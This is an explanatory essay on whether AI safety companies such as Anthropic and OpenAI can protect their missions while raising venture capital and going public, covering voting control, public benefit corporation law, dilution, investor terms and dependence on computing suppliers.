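# Whether an AI safety company can keep control of its mission while raising venture capital and going public

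## What control of a company is, and why outside money threatens it

Shareholders own a company, directors govern it, and a chief executive runs it from day to day. Control is the power to choose the directors and to decide who can change that power. Control matters more than usual in a company founded to make artificial intelligence safe, because the company may one day have to hold back a lucrative product. It also needs far more capital than its founders or donors can supply, and investors usually want some power in return. The two largest companies with this problem are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021.

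### Shares, votes and the board

A share normally carries economic rights and votes. The economic rights are a claim on dividends and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. The votes give shareholders a say in a short list of decisions, chiefly the election of the board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Even a shareholder with 90% of the votes cannot order an engineer to delay a model, but they can replace directors until the board gives the order.

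Shareholders usually elect a board by casting one vote per share for each open seat, so a holder with 51% of the votes fills every seat. Control therefore does not fall in proportion to ownership. A founder whose stake drops from 90% to 51% gives up much of the profit but still controls the board. At 49%, the founder can lose every seat if the other shareholders vote together.

The charter, or certificate of incorporation, creates the classes of shares and sets how each class votes. It can also separate voting rights from economic rights. Anthropic's founders, for example, hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single share that has no claim on profits. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, the board ordinarily proposes a change to the charter and the holders of a majority of the votes approve it. So unless the charter sets a stricter requirement, whoever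 can elect the directors can usually also change how directors are elected.

Directors of an ordinary corporation also have legal duties to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders above their own (the duty of loyalty). Courts give honest and informed directors wide latitude, including to spend on safety when that serves the business in the long run, but much less to directors who declare that shareholders' returns come second. Anthropic and OpenAI have both become public benefit corporations, a legal form that widens directors' duties. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced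 AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors room to refuse a profit, but it does not determine who the directors are.

### How outside money comes in

A venture round is a private sale of newly issued shares to investors the company chooses. The company gets the money, and existing shareholders end up with a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. Suppose the founders own the whole company, and in each round it sells new shares amounting to a fifth of the enlarged company. Over four rounds, their stake falls to 80%, 64%, 51.2% and about 41%. With one vote per share, they lose their majority in the fourth round. Venture investors also bargain for more power than their percentage gives them. They usually buy preferred stock, whose holders are paid before other shareholders if the company is sold or wound up, and they often ask for a board seat and a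 right to veto certain steps.

Late funding rounds dilute existing shareholders less because the company is already worth so much. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round at a valuation of $965 billion, so the new investors received less than 7% of the company and the round shifted little voting power. But investors who buy at that valuation need the company to become worth much more, and a company that has promised them growth will find it harder to halt that growth.

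An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. In the United States, the company files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC reviews the company's disclosures but does not judge whether the shares are a good investment. Companies can first submit a draft confidentially. Anthropic did so in June 2026 and said this gave it the option to go public. Existing shareholders may also sell some of their shares in the offering, and the company receives none of the money from those sales.

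Going public opens a company to the widest possible range of investors, as Fortune noted, and lets early backers and employees sell their shares for cash. In ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, calls the public markets "much bigger than the private markets". Access to more money matters a lot if computing power decides the competition. But once listed, the company can no longer turn away investors it distrusts, as it could when it was private. A hostile fund can buy its shares in the market, and if every share carries one vote, a rich enough buyer can buy enough votes to choose the board.

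### Why a safety-minded lab takes the money

Anthropic's case for raising capital starts from the claim that a safety organisation has to work at the frontier, with the most capable AI systems of the day. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) concedes that useful safety work might in principle be possible on small models, but gives several reasons for thinking that this is not enough. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods behave as models grow. And if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that can probably come only from large models.

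The argument fails if researchers can learn most of the same things from experiments on smaller models, because a safety organisation would then have little reason to build frontier models itself, and so little reason to raise the money. Anthropic acknowledged that, even if its view is right, research with a safety motive could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year, but that training them still cost far less than a scientific project such as the Hubble Space Telescope. That comparison no longer holds. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's computing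 commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its investments may seem "irresponsibly large at first glance", as quoted in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026).

Most of this spending lies ahead. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes this loss to an accounting effect. As Anthropic's value rose, it had to book a higher value for notes that convert into its shares. Anthropic went public to pay for computing it had promised to buy, not because it had run out of cash.

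### The view that the money has already decided the matter

Critics of this strategy argue that a lab gives up its mission when it takes outside money, whatever is in its charter. Only investors and large technology companies can pay for frontier computing, and they expect a return. If a lab gives up more of that return for safety than is prudent to avoid lawsuits and protect its reputation, these funders will back a rival instead. The labs that stay at the frontier are then the ones that behave like profit-maximisers. On this view, a safety structure survives only while it does little to reduce anyone's returns, and if nobody has ever used a veto, its existence is poor evidence that anyone could. Some critics add that safety-minded labs make matters worse by racing each other.

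The critics can cite Anthropic's conduct in 2026. Ortutay and Condon point out that it filed for its IPO only weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing the most advanced AI, and that the proceeds could pay for faster expansion. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

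Anthropic's IPO, however, shows that a company can raise enormous sums without handing over the votes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that public benefit status might lead some investors to value the stock lower. Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares that carry little power over the company, and they opened 34% above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers may have accepted that the company will sometimes put safety before profit, or they may have assumed that it never will, and the sale does not show which.

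The disagreement is about how the pressure reaches the company. A well-drafted charter can deal with pressure that comes through votes, but it can do much less about a company's dependence on its next source of funds, its computing suppliers and staff who could leave.

### Three meanings of keeping control

Keeping control of a mission can mean that its defenders hold formal power, that they can bear the consequences of using it, or that they do use it for the mission. A company can have any of these without the others.

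Formal power is the legal right to elect directors, dismiss a chief executive or block a decision. OpenAI's nonprofit board had this power when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors had a clear legal right to fire him but could not make their decision last. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, so nobody knows whether a board with a safety objection would have fared better.

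Turning down sales can become more expensive as a company grows. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It gave up possible sales but had no existing business to put at risk. Its business is now much larger, and Anthropic told investors that it took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, its commitments of $800 billion equal almost twelve years of sales. Anthropic can meet them only by growing, so any long pause would be far more expensive now than in 2022.

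A large AI company can still refuse a demand on principle. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" and drive customers away however the litigation ends. This is the best recent example of a lab accepting harm to its business to uphold a principle. But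 the dispute concerned one customer's use of existing models, and Anthropic was still private. Withholding a new flagship model from every customer would be a much harder test.

People with both the power and the means to intervene may also fail to act. Stokel-Walker notes that a safety committee in OpenAI's nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Outsiders have trouble learning how the committee uses that authority because, the law professor Ellen Aprill told him, such companies don't have to make much public. Kevin Frazier, another legal scholar, had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's management defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of the trustees who elect most of that board "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

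### Three questions for judging a structure

Any arrangement for protecting a mission, however complicated, can be judged by asking:

1. Who picks the directors?
2. Who can change that rule?
3. What would a refusal to make money cost those who refuse?

Control of a board depends on how many seats it has and who can appoint or remove the director in each one. On a board of seven, the right to name one director gives its holder a say in the board's decisions, but control requires the right to name four, and those four must stay loyal to the purpose they were chosen to serve.

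The power to change the rule for electing directors matters as much as the power to elect them, but it gets less attention. If a body elects a majority of directors under a clause that other people can delete, it keeps that majority only as long as they allow it. The most obvious way to take it away is to amend the charter, but a merger or replacing the body's members can have the same effect.

Founders and employees with most of their wealth in the company's shares would lose money from a refusal. That is the argument for a mission guardian, meaning a person or body that has power over a company in order to protect its mission and gains nothing from its profits. A guardian without shares loses no money when the share price falls, but it may still face lawsuits, angry staff and a company too weak to do the safety work for which it exists.

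An ordinary listed company with one vote per share does badly on all three questions. Shareholders elect the directors, shareholders and directors together can change the rules, and directors who give up large profits risk losing their seats. These questions do not establish whether those who hold power will use it for the mission, which has to be judged by what they do.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026

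Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. A trust can elect four of the company's seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

OpenAI is still private. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but ruled out going public in 2026, with Altman citing AI safety risks (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December 1 the expected date was the first half of that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). OpenAI was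 also seeking up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it cut both figures when investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Brockman has since told an interviewer that 2027 is the "most likely" year for the listing (Lichtenberg, *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public*, 2026).

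## Writing the mission into the company's legal form

Founders can write a mission into the charter before they take outside money. In Delaware, they can do this in an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation (PBC). The choice changes what directors may give up for the mission, but by default shareholders elect the directors in either form.

### What an ordinary company may give up

On the usual reading of Delaware law, directors of an ordinary corporation may help employees, customers or the public only as far as this also serves shareholders in the long run. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) cites several court decisions in support of this reading, including eBay v. Newmark (2010), a dispute over the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Some scholars find the cases ambiguous or think this limit applies only in narrow circumstances. In any case,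 a cautious board can simply declare that a step is in the shareholders' long-term interest.

An AI company's board can nearly always justify caution as good for shareholders. If it delays a model by six months, it can argue that a disaster would bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. The board gets into difficulty when it admits that shareholders will never recover the cost, for example if it permanently shelves a lawful and very profitable model to protect people who will never be customers. The directors of an ordinary corporation would also have trouble accepting a lower bid from a more careful buyer, because since the Revlon decision of 1986 Delaware courts have expected a board that sells control to seek the best price it can reasonably get.

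### What the Delaware statute changes

Maryland passed the first law for companies of this kind in 2010, and Dammann counted such laws in 42 states and the District of Columbia as of the end of 2023. There are two main versions. *A Tall Order* (Brakman Reiser, 2026) explains that the "benefit corporation" came first. B Lab, a nonprofit that also certifies companies, developed it for businesses that aim at a general public benefit. Delaware's version, the PBC, dates from 2013 and requires a specific benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware PBCs, and Elon Musk's xAI was for a time a Nevada benefit corporation.

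The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the charter to state that the company is a public benefit corporation and identify at least one public benefit it will promote. Almost any purpose qualifies, because the benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Anthropic's directors, for example, could cite its stated purpose to justify either releasing a model or withholding it.

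The directors must then balance this benefit with the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects, but the statute does not specify how to weigh or rank them.

Delaware law also protects directors from second-guessing. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and avoid any choice that every sensible person would reject. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. Unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith. A Delaware charter can free directors from paying damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones, so a director who neglects the mission will usually owe no damages.

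At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the benefit. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

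Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and only if they hold enough stock on the day they file. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. If a listed company is worth $1 trillion, plaintiffs would therefore need only $2 million worth of shares, or 0.0002% of the company.

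A listing therefore makes such a suit far easier to bring. When Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, plaintiffs would have needed to own about $19 billion of its stock. For a listed company of the same size, $2 million is enough. OpenAI is still private, and the threshold there would be about $25 billion at the valuation it has been seeking.

### Permission without compulsion

Suppose a PBC has finished a model that it expects to earn $10 billion in a year, and its safety staff see a 1% chance that criminals will use the model to cause a catastrophe. Reasonable people would approve either releasing the model or holding it back, so either decision probably satisfies the statute if the directors inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. A shareholder who sued over the lost profit or the neglected mission would probably lose.

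Even a successful plaintiff might gain little. Dammann points out that shareholders often lose no money when a company fails the public, so they have no damages to claim. They could still ask a court to order the board to act differently, but few investors will pay for a lawsuit that won't win them damages.

The public cannot sue when a company breaks a promise in its charter. Dammann notes that if a charter promises to support a city's economy, the city has no claim when the company fails to do so. The same holds when the intended beneficiary is humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions from OpenAI, but they relied on their authority over its nonprofit's charitable purpose.

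Shareholders also elect the directors and can remove them. *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) concludes that, apart from requiring a stated social purpose, the form allocates control much as an ordinary corporation does. This exposes a PBC to takeover, and the more profit it sacrifices, the greater the risk. Suppose a listed PBC is worth $100 billion now and would be worth $130 billion if it stopped sacrificing profit. A buyer could pay $115 billion for the whole company, turn it back into an ordinary corporation and make $15 billion. Anthropic addressed this by giving a trust the power to elect most of its board.

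### How a company leaves the form

A PBC can become an ordinary corporation through a routine charter amendment, which needs a board resolution and the votes of a majority of the outstanding voting shares. Unvoted shares count as votes against the change. If 80% of the shares are voted, the change needs more than 62.5% of the votes cast.

Delaware once made it harder for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. In 2013 an existing company needed approval from 90% of its outstanding shares to become a PBC, and shareholders who objected had appraisal rights, which let them demand a court-set price for their stock. Legislators lowered the threshold to two-thirds in 2015. In 2020 they abolished both that requirement and the two-thirds vote needed to stop being a PBC. Becoming a PBC is now less risky for founders and investors, but the status also binds them less. In response, Fisch and Solomon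 asked what value the statute still offered a company if shareholders could abandon the form so freely.

A charter can restore the barrier to giving up PBC status by requiring a supermajority vote. Dammann examined the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet acquired a business. Only four required a supermajority to give up PBC status. Of the other 15, 13 required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to use such a requirement but did not apply it to PBC status.

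Nevada's law is stricter on paper than Delaware's. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter requires two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote, before a company can give up benefit corporation status. The company must also post a yearly report on its website that assesses it against a standard developed by an independent body. A single director can sue to enforce the company's purpose, and the articles of incorporation can give any other person the same right. A Nevada company could therefore give an outside safety organisation the right to sue, an option the Delaware statute does not offer.

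xAI shows how little those rules can matter in practice. It appears in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business portal, as an ordinary corporation formed on March 9, 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), which cites the legal advocacy group LASST, xAI became a benefit corporation that April and gave up the status in May 2024. If it followed the statute, two-thirds of every class agreed, including any class that outside investors held. xAI nevertheless went on describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation from November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, until at least May 2025.

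Outsiders did not notice for more than a year that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) still listed it as one in May 2025, and so did the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure Mandate* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, in July. The change was reported that August. Nevada's benefit corporation chapter does not list the attorney general among those who may sue a company for drifting from its mission, though the index credited the attorney general with independent power to do so. The board prepares the report on the company's compliance, and nobody has to audit it, but The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* had told readers that an outsider would assess compliance every year.

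None of this shows that investors forced the change, and the Future of Life Institute gives no reason for it. But if a company can drop the status without journalists or specialist monitors noticing, the status cannot do much to constrain its managers.

### What studies of these companies have found

Investors fund PBCs. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) used Delaware's full list of PBCs to identify 295 that had raised early-stage money between 2013 and 2019. These companies raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 rounds from 1,076 investors, many of them mainstream, profit-seeking venture funds. Annual investment grew from $139 million in 2014 to $871 million in 2019. PBCs were still a small part of the market, raising $633 million in 2018, about 0.5% of American venture capital that year. Anthropic's $65 billion round in 2026 was roughly 25 times the study's total.

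PBCs raised money at about the same stages as other start-ups, but in slightly smaller rounds. The paper suggests that the legal form may have been secondary for the funds. Venture money had grown much faster than the supply of promising companies, so a fund that wanted a stake in a good one might accept a legal form it would not have chosen. If so, an AI company that investors are eager to back can insist on the form with little harm to its fundraising. However, the sample contains only companies that found funding, so it cannot show how many other PBCs investors turned away.

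The same study gives some support to the suspicion that companies engage in "purpose washing", adopting the form for publicity while pursuing profit as before. PBCs that sell to consumers raised more on average than other PBCs. That would make sense if the form were mainly a marketing device, but also if customers reward companies for doing good. Enforcement of the reporting rules was weak. Dorff and colleagues cite an earlier survey by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, in which only 8% of the benefit corporations had produced a benefit report.

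Evidence on listed PBCs is thinner. The first, the education company Laureate, went public in February 2017. Dammann had financial data for 17 of his 19 companies and compared each with 20 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size that had been public for the same length of time. On average, the PBCs had losses equal to 17% of their assets, compared with 12% for the others. The PBCs' market value was 3.9 times the value of their assets, compared with 3.2 times for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The PBCs paid lower dividends and carried less debt, which would leave managers more room to spend on a mission. With so few companies, a real difference in profits could easily go undetected. The study covers only each company's first year as a listed PBC, so it doesn't show whether the mission or the share price held up later.

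Dammann is fairly optimistic about the charters. Of the 19 companies, 16 had at least one device that made their commitment more credible: a required supermajority vote to give up the legal form, shares with unequal votes, or certification by B Lab. That count is generous, because certification records past conduct and binds nobody. Without it, the number falls to 11. Nine of those had shares with unequal votes, which protect a mission only while the people who hold the extra votes believe in it. No charter made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit. Dammann also found that companies with more experienced law firms tended to have stronger provisions, so some of the weakness may come from lawyers who were new to the form.

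### Whether the form is more than a label

The best legal argument for the PBC form is that it protects directors who put the mission ahead of profit. A PBC's board can permanently shelve a model, or sell to a careful buyer at a lower price, and openly give the mission as its reason. An ordinary company's board would have to claim that the decision will eventually benefit shareholders. Courts have had few chances to test the limits of this protection, and Dorff and colleagues count the lack of case law among the form's main drawbacks.

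The legal form may also influence people who don't expect a lawsuit. According to *A Strong First Step* (2026), an essay on Dorff's later book about PBCs, boards that take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not just its effect on profit. Staff can appeal to the same duty when they object to a launch. An AI lab depends on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, so their expectations may constrain managers more than a lawsuit would. But employees often own stock, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against a nonprofit board whose only duty was to the mission.

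Jones (2026), in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, doubts that a legal form can change much, because people usually choose profit over altruism. Other sceptics argue that ordinary corporations are already free enough to serve a social purpose. Both objections are persuasive for day-to-day decisions, where a board can justify most safety spending as prudent. They are weaker in the rare case where a sacrifice is large, permanent and impossible to defend as good business. The legal form can't make directors want to make such a sacrifice, but it could affect whether directors who already want to will dare to do it.

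Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on corporate law and AI, observes that the leading labs have converged on the public benefit corporation (PBC), and that this form distributes authority over safety decisions but doesn't determine what those decisions should be. Founders who want more than permission to pursue the mission have to add protections through the rules on who elects the board and who can amend the charter, and investors will want a say in both.

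## Raising venture capital without handing over the board

Investors gain power over a start-up in two ways. Each funding round dilutes the founders' votes a little, and the contracts that come with the shares can give investors board seats and vetoes immediately.

### How five rounds use up a majority

If a company sells 20% of itself in each round, its founders keep 80% of their previous stake each time, so after five rounds they have 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Start-ups usually also set shares aside for staff. If another 5% of the enlarged company goes to staff in each round, the founders keep 75% of their previous stake each time and end up with 0.75⁵, or about 24%.

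| Round | Founders, if staff get no shares | Founders, if staff get 5% a round | Staff | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 3 | 51% | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 4 | 41% | 32% | 14% | 55% |
| 5 | 33% | 24% | 15% | 61% |

Because of the staff shares, the founders lose their majority in the third round instead of the fourth. At that point nobody has a majority, and the founders can still win a vote if the staff side with them. But staff often hold options, which carry no vote until the holder turns them into shares. By the fourth round, the investors can outvote everyone else if they act together.

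A higher valuation slows the founders' dilution. A company that raises $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion sells 20% of itself, but at $10 billion it sells only 10%. If it sells 10% in each of five rounds and gives no shares to staff, the founders keep 59%.

### Terms that shift power faster than percentages

Founders can hold most of the votes and still lack control of the board, because investors usually negotiate seats by contract. Commonly, the founders choose two directors, the investors choose two, and both sides agree on a fifth. Founders with 56% of the shares then fill only 40% of the seats, and the fifth director casts the deciding vote when the two sides disagree, including on whether to replace the chief executive. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, found that founders typically control the board when a company starts. Independent directors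 join the median board after the second financing and hold the tie-breaking vote. Venture investors gain control at later stages.

Investors also ask for protective provisions, which forbid the company to take certain steps without their consent, typically issuing new shares, amending the charter or selling the company. A veto cannot force a company to act, but a veto over new shares gives investors strong bargaining power when the company is short of money. If a start-up has six months of cash left, investors whose consent is needed for the next round can demand another board seat or a new chief executive in return. Broughman and Fried (2018), in *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms that Go Public?*, note that venture funds invest in stages partly to gain this kind of leverage.

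Investors can use the same veto to block a safeguard for the mission. If founders wait until the third round to give a trust the right to elect directors, they have to amend the charter, and investors with a veto over amendments can refuse. Founders can avoid this by writing the safeguard into the charter before the first round, when they don't need anyone's permission.

Some contracts let investors force a sale through a drag-along clause, which allows a stated majority of shareholders to sell the whole company and obliges the others to sell with them. Investors may welcome a sale that founders would reject, because preferred stock pays its holders first. Suppose a fund paid $100 million for 40% of a company and can take either its $100 million back first or 40% of the sale price. If a buyer offers $150 million, the fund takes its $100 million and everyone else shares $50 million. The fund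 breaks even, but the founders lose the company and the buyer can drop the mission. Founders can guard against this by requiring their own consent, or a mission guardian's, for any forced sale.

Most of a venture fund's control rights end at an IPO. The funds have to convert their preferred stock into common stock, so they lose their vetoes, and their directors begin to leave the board. The funds usually start selling their shares after a 180-day lock-up. The legal scholars Bernard Black and Ronald Gilson argued in 1998 that founders accept venture money partly because an IPO can return control to them. They compared this prospect to a call option, a right to buy something later on terms fixed in advance.

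### How many founders get control back

Broughman and Fried tried to measure what that option is worth. They identified 18,809 American start-ups that received their first venture money between 1990 and 2012 and raised at least $5 million in total. They randomly selected 700 of the 1,961 that went public by the end of 2012 and obtained data for 652. Using filings from the IPO and from about one and three years later, they recorded whether a founder was chief executive and how many votes the founders held. They counted a founder as having weak control if he or she was chief executive, and strong control if the founders together also held at least 30% of the votes.

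A founder was chief executive at 41% of the companies at the IPO and 21% three years later. Founders had strong control at 7% of the companies at the IPO and 2.5% (16 of 652) three years later. At the IPO, founders held 11% of the votes on average and filled 15% of the board seats. The 11% is lower than the 24% in the table because the companies had gone through an average of five venture rounds, the IPO diluted the founders further, and the study recorded no votes for founders who had left the company and owned less than 5%.

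About 36% of the companies were no longer public after three years, often because another company had bought them. Other founders stopped being CEO while their company stayed public, and the data do not show how many left willingly. The odds of a founder keeping control are far lower when counted from the first venture funding, because most start-ups never reach an IPO. Broughman and Fried estimate that only 0.4% of start-ups that first raised venture money between 1990 and 2002 went public with a founder in strong control who kept that control for three years.

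Success helped founders keep control only slightly. Founders had strong control at 15% of the 27 companies with the largest IPOs in the sample. Founders who made more money for their investors did not keep control more often, and by some measures they kept it less often. A founder who gives up control early and hopes to earn it back by doing well is therefore making a very poor bet. But the sample ends in 2012, before private investors began to put tens of billions of dollars into single companies. It also doesn't measure whether companies kept their missions, which can depend on more than whether the founder stays in control, since founders may abandon a mission that their replacements would have respected.

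### What a sought-after company can ask for

Founders with many willing investors can get better terms. Only about 5% of the companies in Broughman and Fried's sample went public with share classes that carry different voting rights, but about 15% of those that first raised venture money from 2005 onwards did. According to an article from ECGI, a corporate governance research network, founders and executives tend to hold most of the board seats when capital is abundant. The article's extreme example is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which raised billions of dollars from investors who accepted its founder as the only director. FTX collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted the founder of fraud.

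AI founders have had similar success. Delaware law lets a charter give one director more votes than the others, so a founder with five votes on a board of five can outvote the other four directors combined. Press reports in 2025 said that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had such a vote at her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Investors also backed Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, even though the company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

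Wasserman, in *The throne vs. the kingdom*, studied 6,130 American start-ups and found that those whose founders still controlled the board or held the chief executive's job were significantly less valuable. He attributes this to founders' dependence on outsiders, who want power in return for money and skills. Causation could also run the other way, because a struggling company attracts fewer investors who might replace its founder. A company that investors compete to fund has a better chance of avoiding the trade-off between control and value.

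Anthropic raised $141 billion before its listing and gave its preferred investors one board seat out of seven. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that under the charter as of October 2026, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and a trust elected the other four. Under an earlier charter, certain steps listed in an unpublished agreement needed approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board. 61% of a full board is five directors, so the trust's four could not have approved such a step alone. The later charter dropped this rule, but anti-dilution terms still protected the investors' stake if their director objected to certain new share issues. loops thinks a separate private agreement probably gave that director further powers.

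Anthropic also sold non-voting shares to its two largest strategic investors. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock and Amazon about $5 billion. After the IPO, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). If they had held ordinary shares instead, they would have had about 14% of the general vote between them, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% and all the ordinary shares split the rest. Their stock carries no vote on general matters, but it generally becomes voting stock if they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

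Caps on investors' ownership protected Anthropic less than they seemed to. Contracts limited Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, and Fortune (2026) described Google's limit as a hard cap. But Zinner found in the IPO filing that each investor could waive its own cap. A cap protects the company only if someone other than the investor has to agree to lift it. Amazon's 14.6% stake is above its limit, although the contract may measure ownership differently.

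Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares, so the company gets the money now and postpones the dilution. The lender has no vote until the notes convert, but the company still owes the money if they never do. In mid-2026 Amazon held $6.2 billion of older, interest-free Anthropic notes that had not converted because the shares would have taken its stake above 12%. If such notes reached maturity unconverted, Amazon could demand cash or deduct the debt from what it owed Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Amazon received shares in exchange for notes when Anthropic went public.

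### Pressure from suppliers

A shareholder without votes can still have considerable influence if it also supplies the company's computers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own stock in Anthropic and sell it computing capacity. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the IPO, and Zinner notes that five of them already supplied Anthropic with chips or capacity. Broadcom, for example, leases equipment to Anthropic, offers it credit to pay the rent and bought about $1 billion of its stock.

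Google's financing shows how a supplier could press Anthropic without a vote. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request, but it can defer part of that money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses set targets. Google's share purchase at the IPO used up half of the $20 billion. If Anthropic stopped selling a model for safety reasons, it could lose access to some of the remaining $10 billion just when its income fell. Amazon offered up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, which become available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

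Suppliers can also withdraw computing capacity. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is available. SpaceX also develops language models that compete with Claude (SiliconANGLE, 2026). From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic would struggle to replace that capacity quickly. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month. The analyst Nick Patience, who reported the survey, thinks using several suppliers protects Anthropic but also gives the largest cloud companies considerable influence over its costs.

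Zinner points out that none of this proves a supplier has ever used its position to influence a safety decision. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would also hurt itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026. But Amazon makes those gains when Anthropic grows, so it has little financial reason to support a pause.

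Outsiders have trouble tracing these relationships. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and identified eighteen ties to suppliers, investors and hosts. Each side named the other in only four of them.

### What a pause in sales would cost

Anthropic's computing contracts also pressure it to keep selling. Its commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

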